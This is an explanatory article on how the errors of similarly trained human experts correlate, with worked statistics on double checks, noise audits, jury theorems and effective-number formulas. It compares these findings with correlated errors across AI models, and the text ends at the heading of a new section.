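# Correlated errors among similarly trained human experts, and how they compare with AI monoculture

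## Why it matters whether experts err independently

Many professions guard against experts' mistakes by asking a second expert. For example, a second radiologist may read a scan, or a second examiner may compare fingerprints. This works to the extent that the second expert does not repeat the first one's mistake, a condition statisticians call independence of errors. A common argument about artificial intelligence (AI) relies on the same condition. According to this argument, human mistakes are idiosyncratic, so a second opinion tends to catch them, while a fault in a widely used AI system recurs wherever the system runs.

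In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, compared weapons that select their own targets with weapons that wait for a person's approval. A software flaw in one autonomous weapon probably exists in every identical one, so a whole fleet could fail at once. People, by contrast, "tend to be idiosyncratic", and Scharre thought it "extremely unlikely" that thousands of them would all make the identical mistake. Even if that is true, thousands of soldiers may still make similar mistakes often enough to matter. A patient who seeks a second opinion also needs something more demanding, which is that two particular doctors do not miss the same tumour.

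Later writers often take the point for granted. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) begin *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* by observing that algorithms are replacing "idiosyncratic human judgment" in hiring, lending, medicine and criminal justice. They then reject several of the usual objections to relying on one algorithm, so AI's critics are not the only ones who assume that human judgment is idiosyncratic.

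Many hospitals also rely on experts erring independently when they require two nurses or pharmacists to check certain dangerous drugs separately before a patient receives them. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices in the United States, gives the reason: "Two people working independently are unlikely to make the same mistake."

### What the terms mean

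*Double-Checking* (David U, 2003), reprinted from an ISMP bulletin, describes a real dosing mistake that helps to clarify the terms. A pharmacist correctly calculated that an infant needed 0.068 millilitres of interferon, but typed 0.68 into the computer. A second pharmacist repeated the calculation and also got 0.068, but misread the 0.68 on the screen as 0.068. The mistake reached the patient.

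The error here is the tenfold difference between the volume on the screen and the volume the infant needed. In general, an error is the difference between an expert's judgment and the truth, or just a wrong answer where answers are simply right or wrong. To count errors, researchers need to establish the truth, which they call the ground truth, without relying on the judgments they are testing. The prescription and some arithmetic give the correct dose, but confirming a diagnosis may take a biopsy or months of waiting to see how the illness develops.

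Two experts' errors are independent if knowing that one of them is wrong about a case does not change the chance that the other is wrong about it. David U, who headed the Canadian sister organisation of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), separates mistakes that arise in one person's mind from mistakes that the task provokes. If one pharmacist slips in multiplication, there is no reason to expect the next to do so. But if a screen displays decimal points badly, U sees a high probability that both will go wrong, even when each works alone. ISMP acknowledges the same problem with confusing labels and packages. So organisations that promote double checks claim independence only for certain mistakes.

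Errors are correlated when they fall on the same cases more often than they would if they were independent. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a hospital tests its clinicians and an AI model on the same 1,000 cases. The clinicians are wrong on 9.5% of them and the model on 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on about seven cases (0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71%). Instead, both are wrong on fifteen, roughly twice as many. The model is still of some use as a second reader, since it is right on 80 of the 95 cases the clinicians get wrong, compared with about 88 if the errors were independent.

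Frequent agreement between experts doesn't show that their errors are correlated. Two excellent doctors agree about most patients because both are right. To find out whether their errors are correlated, researchers have to look at the cases they get wrong.

In a monoculture, many decisions come from one method or model, or from several that make similar errors. The word comes from farming, where a field planted with a single crop can fail all at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, applied it to many decision-makers who rely on the same algorithm. They proved that this convergence can lower the overall quality of decisions even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives for any one user. This can happen without the kind of sudden shock that makes a crop fail.

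*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points out that trying another institution protects people far less when monoculture makes institutions err together, and that the same people can be harmed repeatedly. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), errors become perfectly correlated when every institution uses the same model. This is best read as a limiting case because, as Amoei and colleagues note, a language model can return different answers to identical inputs. Buying from several companies doesn't guarantee independent errors either. In *ClinEdge* (2026), a test on difficult real patient cases, seven AI systems failed together more often than expected by chance.

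Nothing in the definition confines monoculture to machines. A profession whose members all learned one flawed method would qualify.

### What independence is worth

Suppose three doctors read the same scans, each is right on 90% of them, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.243, because any of the three may be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right on 97.2% of scans and wrong on 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single doctor. If the three always err together, the majority is wrong on 10% of scans, even though each doctor is as accurate as in the independent case.

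A hospital might also use the three doctors as a safety net, where only one of them needs to notice the problem. (This ignores the cost of false alarms.) If each doctor misses it one time in ten, three independent doctors will all miss it once in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), while three who always err together will miss it once in ten.

The cases in between are more realistic. In a simple model of them, the three doctors reason identically on a randomly chosen share of scans and independently on the rest, and each doctor is right 90% of the time in both groups.

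| Share of scans on which the three reason as one | Majority is right | All three are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 0.1% |
| One in ten | 96.5% | 1.1% |
| Half | 93.6% | 5.1% |
| All | 90.0% | 10.0% |

A small correlation between the doctors' errors barely reduces the accuracy of a majority vote, but it greatly increases the chance that all three miss something. If they reason identically on only a tenth of the scans, that chance is already eleven times what it would be if they erred independently. How much harm a given correlation does therefore depends on whether the second and third opinions are used to outvote a mistaken doctor or to catch anything the first one missed.

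A majority vote can be more accurate when errors are related than when they are independent. If no two of the three doctors ever misread the same scan, the majority would always be right. But if their mistakes always fell in pairs, with two doctors wrong and one right, the majority would be wrong on 15% of scans, a higher error rate than any of the doctors has alone.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published the general result in 1785. If a group votes on a question with two possible answers, and each member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, independently of the others, then the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties).

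The effect is strong even for mediocre judges. If 101 people are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 98% of the time. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares such people to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, where the bias shows more reliably as the number of tosses grows. But if all 101 err together, their majority is right only 60% of the time, the same as one person.

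Medication safety uses the same kind of arithmetic. In the bulletin that David U reprinted, a pharmacy makes a mistake in 5% of prescriptions. People find about 95% of mistakes when they check someone else's work, so 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, of prescriptions should reach a patient with a mistake. ISMP likewise calculates that a double check can reduce an error rate from 10% to 0.5%.

The multiplication is sound only if the checker's 5% applies to the mistakes that the first person actually makes. Part of the evidence for the 5% figure comes from errors that researchers planted in medication carts and sample orders. Planted errors may well be easier to spot than one that a confusing label has already led a competent pharmacist to make. Other studies that ISMP lists found very different rates. In a simulation of sepsis care, double-checking caught every wrong vial but only 33% of dosing errors.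 Catching 33% of errors would reduce a 10% error rate to 6.7%.

Results from hospital wards are weaker than the arithmetic suggests. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier review that found insufficient evidence that two checkers produce fewer medication errors than one. Of the review's three good-quality studies, one found an improvement, one found none, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the procedure. Correlated errors are one possible explanation, and another is that nurses under pressure skip the check. Those who do it often do it together, so two people checking a dose don't necessarily make independent judgments. In a 2016 survey that ISMP cites, only a quarter of practitioners thought independence essential to a double check, and three-quarters preferred to do it jointly.

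### Experts who learned the same things

Statisticians who study how to combine expert opinions doubted that experts err independently long before anyone worried about algorithmic monoculture. In *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, Winkler (1981) developed a method for merging experts' forecasts that allows for dependence between their errors, and found the merged forecast "quite sensitive to the degree of dependence". Winkler explained the dependence by noting that experts often share some training and experience, and may see the same data and use similar statistical tools.

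Peter Morris made much the same point in a 1986 comment in *Statistical Science*. He wrote that "in most situations most experts have access to the same basic information" (quoted in Broomell and Budescu, 2009, *Why Are Experts Correlated?*). He added that people with similar academic and professional training may also use overlapping methods, and that public reports and open discussion bring their judgments even closer together.

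Most of this correlation requires no contact between the experts. *Jury Theorems* identifies the assumption that people who never confer must err independently as a mistake. Two radiologists who don't know of each other may look at the same misleading image with the same textbook rule in mind. If one gets it wrong, that is some evidence that the image or the rule is at fault, which raises the chance that the other gets it wrong too. A secret ballot prevents voters from copying one another, but they still share evidence, concepts and methods. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call Condorcet's independence premise "notoriously violated".

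These are reasons to expect some correlation, but they don't establish its size, which matters a lot in practice. By a formula that Broomell and Budescu take from earlier work by Robert Clemen and Winkler, ten experts provide as much information as about five independent ones if the correlation between their errors is 0.1, and less than two independent ones would if it is 0.5. A profession at the low end would come fairly close to the picture Scharre had in mind. At the high end, a patient who consulted ten doctors would learn little more than one who consulted two.

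How strongly do the errors of similarly trained experts correlate in the fields where someone has measured it? If they correlate a good deal, does an AI system that is used everywhere differ from such a profession only in degree, or in kind?

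## Shared bias and individual noise in professional judgment

Professionals in the same job often disagree about the same case. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from their book *Noise* (2021), treat this disagreement as one of two components of human error. They call it noise, meaning unwanted variation between experts' judgments of the same case. The other component is bias, the average error of a group of experts. The excerpt illustrates the difference with teams at a shooting range, each team sharing one rifle. A team is biased if its shots land close together but off target, perhaps because the rifle's sight is bent, and noisy if its shots scatter widely around the bull's-eye.

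The book measures total error by the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared distances between the judgments and the truth. Kahneman, a psychologist and Nobel laureate, gives the formula in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, an interview by Evan Nesterak:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose three appraisers value a $300,000 house at $305,000, $310,000 and $315,000. In thousands of dollars, their errors are 5, 10 and 15, so the mean squared error is (25 + 100 + 225) / 3, or about 116.7. Their average error is 10, so bias squared is 100. The valuations differ from their average by 5, 0 and 5, so noise squared is (25 + 0 + 25) / 3, or about 16.7, which added to bias squared gives the mean squared error.

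The book divides noise into three kinds, which strategy+business defines briefly in its review, *How noisy is your company*. Level noise is variation in people's average judgments, as when one judge sentences bank robbers more harshly than another. Pattern noise is variation in how people respond to particular cases. For example, two judges may be equally severe overall, but one is harder on fraud and the other on robbery. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgments of the same case at different times. In *Noise*, an article that preceded the book, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) report that when software developers estimated the time needed for the same task on two separate days, their figures differed by 71% on average.

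### How much professionals disagree

An organisation can measure noise by giving the same cases to several people who do the same job and comparing their answers. Kahneman and his co-authors call this a noise audit. In the book's best-known example, underwriters at an insurance company separately set premiums for the same five invented customers. The median difference between two underwriters was 55% of the average of their two premiums. If the average was $10,000, a difference of that size would mean premiums of $7,250 and $12,750. Claims adjusters differed by 43%. strategy+business also reports that 828 executives were asked how much difference they would expect, and their median answer was 10%.

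The 2016 article describes similar audits at two unnamed financial firms. Managers prepared realistic case files, and about 70 professionals at one firm and 50 at the other put a dollar value on two to four cases each. They all did this on the same day, to prevent leaks, and didn't know that the study was about consistency. On average, two professionals' values for the same case differed by 48% at the first firm and 60% at the second. Experience made little difference, since the figures were 46% and 62% among people with at least five years in the job.

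The book's main legal example is a study of American federal judges. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues interviewed 264 judges in person in 1979 and asked them to sentence the offenders in 16 hypothetical cases of bank robbery or fraud (*Sentence Decisionmaking*, 1981). Each case gave seven facts, such as the offender's age and criminal record, the sum involved, and whether the offender pleaded guilty. The judges could impose any combination of prison, supervision and fines.

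Among the 208 judges in the main analysis, the average prison term was seven years. Two judges chosen at random differed by 3.5 years, according to Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book *Noise*. The facts of the cases accounted for 45% of the variance in prison terms, and differences in the judges' general severity (level noise) accounted for 21%. Most of the remaining 34% came from judges weighing the same facts differently (pattern noise). The judges differed most over how serious robbery was compared with fraud.

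Clancy and colleagues warn that these figures only indicate how much judges disagree and don't measure disparity in real sentences. Real judges know more than seven facts about a case, and the judges in the study might have disagreed less if they had seen fuller files. But the study didn't test whether a judge would give the same sentence twice, so it left out one source of inconsistency.

Anderson, Kling and Stith found a smaller gap in real courts, but they compared only the average sentences of federal judges with similar caseloads. In 1986–87, two typical judges' averages differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. The difference fell to about 11% in the early years of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines, which restricted judges' discretion. Comparing averages captures level noise but misses most pattern noise, because a judge who is unusually hard on fraud and unusually lenient on robbery can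 have an ordinary average.

These studies are good evidence that sharing a profession does not make people interchangeable. The federal judges worked under the same statutes and the underwriters for the same company, yet decisions depended heavily on who handled the case.

But some disagreement of this kind follows from traits that judges share. In a subsample of 116 judges, Clancy and colleagues found that the judges' attitudes, backgrounds and regions explained about 40% of the variation in average prison terms. Southern judges gave longer sentences, while judges who considered themselves liberal gave shorter ones, as did judges who believed that the system deterred offenders from committing further crimes. Two judges with the same outlook would therefore tend to depart from the average in the same direction, so a second opinion from a like-minded judge would be less independent than the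 overall spread suggests.

### The errors that experts share on a case

A profession can be right on average while its members make the same errors on particular kinds of cases. Suppose appraisers tend to overvalue houses with new kitchens and undervalue houses near a planned railway station. If the two errors balance out, the profession has no average bias across all houses. But a homeowner with a new kitchen will probably get too high a valuation from every appraiser.

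For a single house, the two-part formula covers this mistake, because "bias" there means the appraisers' average error on that house. But when researchers look at many cases and define bias as the average error over all of them, and noise as disagreement about the same case, the squares of bias and noise no longer add up to the total. They leave out the shared case error, which is the error all the experts have in common on a particular case after subtracting their overall bias.

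With this part included, each expert's error on a case is the sum of three things:

error = bias + shared case error + individual error

Assume that the shared and individual errors each average zero over many cases, that they are unrelated to each other, and that the experts' individual errors are independent and equally variable. If J experts judge a case separately and someone averages their answers, the expected squared error is:

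bias² + shared variance + individual variance / J

Only the last term shrinks as J grows. When one expert's estimate is too high for reasons particular to that expert, another's is likely to be too low, so averaging cancels some of these individual errors, but it can't cancel an error that is present in every answer.

Suppose the appraisers' bias is 5, and the shared and individual errors each have a standard deviation of 10 (in thousands of dollars). The expected squared error is 25 + 100 + 100 = 225 for one appraisal and 25 + 100 + 10 = 135 for the average of ten. It never falls below 125, however many appraisers the homeowner hires. The table compares these appraisers with a profession that has the same bias and individual variation but no shared case error.

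| Appraisers averaged | Squared error without shared case error | Squared error with shared case error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 225 |
| 2 | 75 | 175 |
| 10 | 35 | 135 |
| 100 | 26 | 126 |
| No limit | 25 | 125 |

In this example, the correlation between two appraisers' errors across houses is 0.5, because half of the variance in each appraiser's errors is shared. Bias aside, Clemen and Winkler's formula implies that ten experts with this level of correlation provide less information than two independent experts.

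A noise audit would find the same amount of noise in both professions. It compares experts with one another, not with the truth, so it cannot detect an error that shifts all their judgments equally. If two appraisers value a house at $310,000 and $320,000, their estimates differ by $10,000, and a shared mistake that adds $30,000 to both would not change that difference.

Kahneman and his co-authors consider it an advantage that noise can be measured without knowing the right answer, since organisations often don't learn it for years, if ever. They compare this to looking at the back of a target, where the holes show how widely the shots scattered but not where the bull's-eye was. The economist Jason Collins points out in a commentary that two inconsistent decisions can't both be right, so a noise audit can prove that somebody is wrong. But it can't show that anybody is right, because people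 who share a bias can agree as closely as people who are accurate.

So the 55% figure doesn't measure how independent the underwriters' errors were. They could have disagreed widely about every customer while all overlooking the same risk. In the judges' study, the 45% of variance that came from the facts of the cases reflects a shared response to those facts, which may have been wise or mistaken. Researchers need cases where they know the correct answer to separate shared error from sound agreement and to estimate the correlation between experts' errors.

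### What limits forecasters

Forecasting tournaments provide such cases, because the outcomes eventually become known. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) analysed a tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of participants estimated the probability of events such as Serbia becoming a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. The researchers divided the forecasters' errors into bias, noise and lack of information.

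They explain the difference between information, noise and bias with a coin game. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and a forecaster has to give the probability of two heads. Without any news, the right answer is 0.25. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss should say 0 after tails and 0.5 after heads. These predictions vary with the outcome, so their variation reflects information. Suppose instead that the researcher reports an unrelated toss and the forecaster mistakes it for the first one. The predictions still move between 0 and 0.5, but the variation is noise because it is unrelated to the outcome. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time is biased, and with no news would say 0.36.

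In the model, an event happens if the sum of all the relevant signals, Z*, is above zero. The forecaster works from a personal reading of the signals, Z, which may omit some and include irrelevant ones. The three components are then:

- bias = mean of Z − mean of Z*
- information = covariance of Z and Z*
- noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

Noise in this sense is broader than individual variation. If every forecaster heard about the same unrelated toss, they would all err in the same way. A noise audit would show perfect agreement, but the model would still count the variation as noise. Forecasters can also share a lack of information, when none of them knows a decisive fact. Noise and lack of information can therefore both contribute to shared case error. The model estimates how closely forecasters' readings move together, but Satopää and colleagues note that this can come from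 shared information or shared noise, and they don't separate the two.

Removing all noise from forecasts made 30 days before the outcome was known would, by the study's estimates, cut their squared error by about half. Removing bias would cut it by about a quarter, and giving forecasters full information would eliminate the rest. A short course in probability was designed mainly to reduce bias, but it helped individuals almost entirely by reducing noise. The best 2% of forecasters, whom the organisers grouped into elite teams, had just over a quarter of the noise of untrained individuals and nearly twice the information.

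These results support Kahneman's view that noise is a large and neglected problem, but they are weaker evidence about whether errors within a profession are independent. The questions ranged from bond yields to Arctic sea ice to minimise the role of specialised knowledge, and the participants were not members of one profession applying one method. Satopää and colleagues also acknowledge that their noise term could include systematic effects that the model misses.

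In a follow-up, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) found that simply averaging forecasts improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. Averaging the forecasts of untrained individuals lowered squared error by about 0.07 through noise reduction but raised it by about 0.02 through increased bias and lost information. (Averaged probabilities tend to be too close to 50%.) Increasing the crowd from 5 forecasters to 75 brought only a small further improvement.

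Independent errors would also produce a plateau, so the plateau alone doesn't show that the forecasters share errors. Averaging five independent forecasts removes 80% of the individual variance, so adding the other seventy can remove at most 20% more. The amount of error remaining at the plateau is more informative, though part of it comes from events that nobody could have foreseen.

### Objections to reducing noise

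Arnold Kling, an economist who reviewed the book for Econlib, argued that if tighter rules should constrain judgment, computers will probably follow those rules better than people. In lending, Kling expected more improvement from better data and better analysis of what causes defaults than from training underwriters. The three-part formula partly supports this objection, because poor data can mislead every underwriter about the same borrower, and making underwriters more consistent would not correct that shared error.

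In the interview with Nesterak, Kahneman responded to the charge of mechanising judgment by saying that people should delay their intuition without giving it up. He said they should first assess the separate aspects of a case, relying on facts as far as possible, and form an overall view only at the end. He also accepted that variety is valuable in some work, such as film reviewing or teams that combine different kinds of expertise. He called the book "premature in a way" because it came after only six or seven years of work on the subject.

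Some ways of reducing noise also turn individual errors into shared ones. Satopää and colleagues mention the risk of making forecasters interpret signals too uniformly. In the appraisers' example, suppose everyone adopts a formula that reproduces the profession's average valuation of each house. The squared error of a single valuation falls from 225 to 125. If everyone instead copies the valuations of one typical appraiser, the squared error of a single valuation stays at 225, and that of the average of ten valuations rises from 135 to 225. A noise audit would show that noise had been eliminated in both cases.

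## How the correlation between experts' errors is measured

Ten appraisers whose errors are correlated tell a homeowner less than ten independent ones would. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much less. They looked for the number of independent experts who would give as precise an estimate as J correlated ones, which is the effective number of experts:

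effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

The error correlation ρ is the correlation between two experts' errors across cases. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they move together perfectly.

The formula for the effective number of experts follows from the variance of their average error. If each expert's errors have variance σ² and any two experts' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average across J experts is the sum of J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ², divided by J². This simplifies to σ²(1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J. For n independent experts the variance would be σ²/n, and setting the two equal gives the effective number, n = J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ). *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same derivation for yes-or-no votes.

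| Experts consulted | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

As the group grows, the effective number of independent experts approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.5, a thousand experts are worth slightly less than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler describe such upper bounds as "remarkably low".

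The formula assumes that every pair of experts has the same error correlation. It also assumes that everyone's errors are equally variable, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out. It ignores bias, because a correlation only reflects how errors vary around their average. Experts in a profession can therefore have uncorrelated errors and still be wrong in the same direction about nearly every case.

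The effective number also describes the result of averaging the experts' answers, but it can mislead a hospital that relies on at least one expert to catch a problem. In the earlier example of three doctors who reason identically on a tenth of scans, the error correlation is 0.1, so the formula gives an effective number of 2.5 independent doctors. But all three miss a problem 1.1% of the time, slightly more often than two independent doctors would (1%).

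### Correlated judgments and correlated errors

The correlation between experts' judgments is easier to measure than the correlation between their errors, because measuring it doesn't require knowing the truth. Broomell and Budescu state Clemen and Winkler's formula in terms of correlated opinions. They also describe a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five facts to forecast how many pages it would sell in a year. The forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Some of that may reflect shared mistakes, but forecasts are also correlated when people correctly predict that one year will be better than another.

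The correlation between experts' judgments can be much higher than the correlation between their errors. Suppose the true values of houses in a city have a standard deviation of $100,000, and appraisers make independent errors with a standard deviation of $10,000. The correlation between two appraisers' valuations is then 0.99, because both follow the true values closely. Someone who used 0.99 to calculate how many independent appraisers a group of ten is equivalent to would get barely more than one, when the correct answer is ten because their errors are uncorrelated.

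*RoPoLL* (2026), a study of panels of AI models that grade other models' answers, applies the 1/ρ ceiling to the correlation between graders' scores. That correlation averaged 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third, so the study infers ceilings of about 2.0 and 1.4 independent graders. These ceilings are probably too low, because graders who can tell good answers from bad ones will give correlated scores even if they never make the same mistake.

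The same problem arises with yes-or-no judgments. If half of all patients are ill, and two doctors each diagnose 90% of the ill and 90% of the healthy correctly, with independent errors, their diagnoses have a correlation of 0.64. The correlation disappears if a researcher looks at the ill and the healthy separately. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) likewise separates cases by their true answer when it measures how much a language model's repeated judgments depend on one another. Two of the models seemed to have much higher correlations than the others, but the difference vanished after this separation.

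### Counting shared mistakes

Suppose two pathologists examine the same 1,000 slides. Each misreads 100 of them, and 40 slides are misread by both. Their joint error rate, the share of slides that both misread, is 4%. If their errors were independent, it would be 1%. When the first pathologist misreads a slide, the second also misreads it 40% of the time.

To calculate ρ for answers that are simply right or wrong, researchers write 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one, and correlate the two lists. If the experts' error rates are e₁ and e₂, this gives:

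ρ = (joint error rate − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

For the pathologists, the correlation is (0.04 − 0.01)/0.09, or 0.33. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts correlations of this kind into the effective-number formula to get the title's figure of two effective votes for a panel of nine AI models.

Another measure is how often two experts are both right or both wrong, but accurate experts score highly on this even when their errors are independent. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives the example of two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time. They match on 90.5% of cases (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05).

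Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this when they compared the mistakes that people and image-recognition programs make on the same pictures. Their measure, error consistency, is a version of a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed matches − matches expected by chance) / (1 − matches expected by chance)

The pathologists are both right about 840 slides and both wrong about 40, so they match on 88%. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so κ is 0.06/0.18, or 0.33. It equals ρ here because the two are equally accurate. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves that in this situation κ can be interpreted as the proportion of answers copied, so the pathologists' results look as if one of them copied a third of the other's answers and worked independently on the rest.

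κ is harder to interpret when experts differ in accuracy. Suppose one doctor is wrong on 5% of cases, and a weaker doctor is wrong on those same cases and on another 15%. The weaker doctor never catches a mistake by the better one, yet κ is only 0.35. If one of two experts makes no errors, κ is always zero. Klein and colleagues also found that estimates of κ are imprecise. In their simulations, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide after 400 cases. The problem is worse in studies of good experts, which may include only a handful of cases that two people both get wrong.

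When a question has several wrong answers, researchers can also measure how often two experts choose the same one when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure and compares it with the rate expected if everyone who erred picked a wrong option at random. On one set of exam questions, two wrong answers picked at random would match 12.7% of the time.

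Random choice is a weak comparison, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. A case might have three plausible misdiagnoses, with 80% of the doctors who err choosing the first and 10% choosing each of the others. Two doctors who err independently would then give the same misdiagnosis 66% of the time, compared with 33% if they chose at random among the three. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates how tempting each wrong answer is from the responses of models outside the pair it is comparing.

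### Hard cases

Errors can also coincide because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose half of all cases are easy and half are hard, and each expert gets 2% of the easy cases and 38% of the hard ones wrong. Two experts work separately, and their errors on any given case are independent.

Each expert is wrong on 20% of cases overall, so if their errors were uncorrelated, both would be wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). Instead, both are wrong on 0.04% of easy cases (0.02 × 0.02) and 14.44% of hard ones (0.38 × 0.38), which averages 7.24%. The error correlation is (0.0724 − 0.04)/0.16, or about 0.20. By the effective-number formula, ten such experts are equivalent to between three and four independent ones, even though no expert's reasoning affects another's.

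Software engineers met this problem when they considered having several teams write the same program separately and letting the results outvote a faulty version. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report, defined the difficulty of an input as the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. They showed that:

joint error rate = (average error rate)² + variance of difficulty

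In the example, difficulty is 0.18 above or below its average of 0.20, so its variance is 0.18², or 0.0324. Adding this to 0.20², or 0.04, gives the 7.24%. Separately written programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Littlewood (2004) thought this probably never happens.

Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation could describe how programs fail together, because the chance of a joint failure varies from input to input. The two experts' correlation of 0.20 likewise does not show that they are 361 times as likely to be wrong together on a hard case as on an easy one.

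Difficulty also depends on the method people use. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extended the theory to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages. If the cases that are hard for one method are easy for the other, two experts who use different methods will both be wrong on 0.76% of cases (0.02 × 0.38), well below the 4% expected if their errors were independent. So a case that is hard for a whole profession may be hard in itself or hard because of how the profession approaches it.

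### Choosing a baseline

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) showed how much a finding that AI models or experts agree too much depends on the baseline, which is how much researchers assume they would agree if they were independent. A simple baseline accounts only for each one's accuracy, while a richer one also accounts for the difficulty of each question.

They reanalysed the answers of 72 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and those of 451 models to about 12,000 harder ones. The models seemed strongly correlated when the baselines allowed only for accuracy. When the baselines also allowed for question difficulty, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

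But the researchers had to infer difficulty from the models' own mistakes, so the result also depended on which models they included. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, they found almost no excess correlation, because a question that all of these models got wrong counted as hard. As they added other companies' models, some of which answered those questions correctly, the excess correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. A similar experiment with programs that predict people's incomes gave the same result. Jo and colleagues conclude that monoculture is hardest to measure when it is present.

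They also proved that a sufficiently rich baseline can account for any pattern of shared errors. With two experts, a researcher can sort the cases into four types: both right, both wrong, only the first wrong, and only the second wrong. Within each type, neither expert's result varies, so no correlation is left. This baseline fits perfectly but doesn't explain why the experts were wrong together.

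Jo and colleagues therefore advise researchers to decide on theoretical grounds which causes of agreement the baseline should cover, and then to check whether their findings hold under other reasonable choices. When they looked more closely at the larger set of models, they found two clusters that matched who had built the models better than they matched ability in particular subjects, so they concluded that some monoculture existed in that set. They couldn't tell whether it existed in the smaller set. The choice of baseline affects only claims about excess correlation, not the share of questions that two models both get wrong.

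### Unpredictable outcomes

Another difficulty is that two forecasters' errors can be perfectly correlated even when neither has made a mistake. Suppose both always give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads. If researchers score heads as 1 and tails as 0, each forecaster's error is −0.5 after heads and +0.5 after tails. The two sets of errors are identical, so ρ is 1.

*Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (2026) sets out the standard way of dividing the squared error of such forecasts:

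mean squared error = chance in the outcome + squared distance between the forecast and the true probability

The first part is the same for every forecaster, and it can be much larger than the second. If the coin forecasters made independent misjudgments, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points around the correct 50%, the two parts would be 0.25 and 0.01. The correlation between their errors would still be 0.25/0.26, or about 0.96.

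This makes *The Oracle's Fingerprint* harder to interpret. The paper compared three AI models' forecasts with the outcomes of 568 yes-or-no questions. Its author, Theodor Spiro, found an average error correlation of 0.77 and concluded that the models function as "a single oracle with noise". But the errors he correlated include the chance in the outcomes, which is the same for every model. Human forecasters' average squared error on the same questions was slightly less than half the models', so chance can account for no more than about half of the models' squared error. If the other half had been independent from model to model, the correlation would have been around 0.5 at most. The models therefore seem to share something besides chance, which could be a lack of information or faulty reasoning.

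Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that other research found among people. The comparison would be fair only if the people answered the same questions, because chance would then raise the correlation between their errors too.

### Which measure to use

A patient who wants a second opinion needs to know how likely the second doctor is to repeat the first one's mistake, for whatever reason. This probability is the joint error rate divided by the first doctor's error rate. In the example of easy and hard cases, a second doctor repeats 36% of the first one's mistakes (7.24/20), compared with 20% if the errors were independent. Correcting this figure for difficulty would be wrong, because the patient usually doesn't know whether the case is hard. Someone who plans to average numerical estimates should use the effective number instead, and allow for bias separately.

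Researchers have to remove the effect of case difficulty before they can attribute shared mistakes to common training. In the same example, the error correlation is 0.20 across all cases but zero within each group, easy and hard, so the overall correlation is not evidence that training is responsible.

This result doesn't rule out shared training as a cause of the errors either. Half the cases might be hard only because every doctor learned the same bad rule, while doctors trained elsewhere get just 2% of them wrong. The profession's own results would look the same whether the difficulty came from the training or from the cases themselves. To tell these apart, researchers need a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the profession's mistakes, such as tumour size or the results of differently trained experts on the same cases.

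## Why similarly trained experts make the same mistakes

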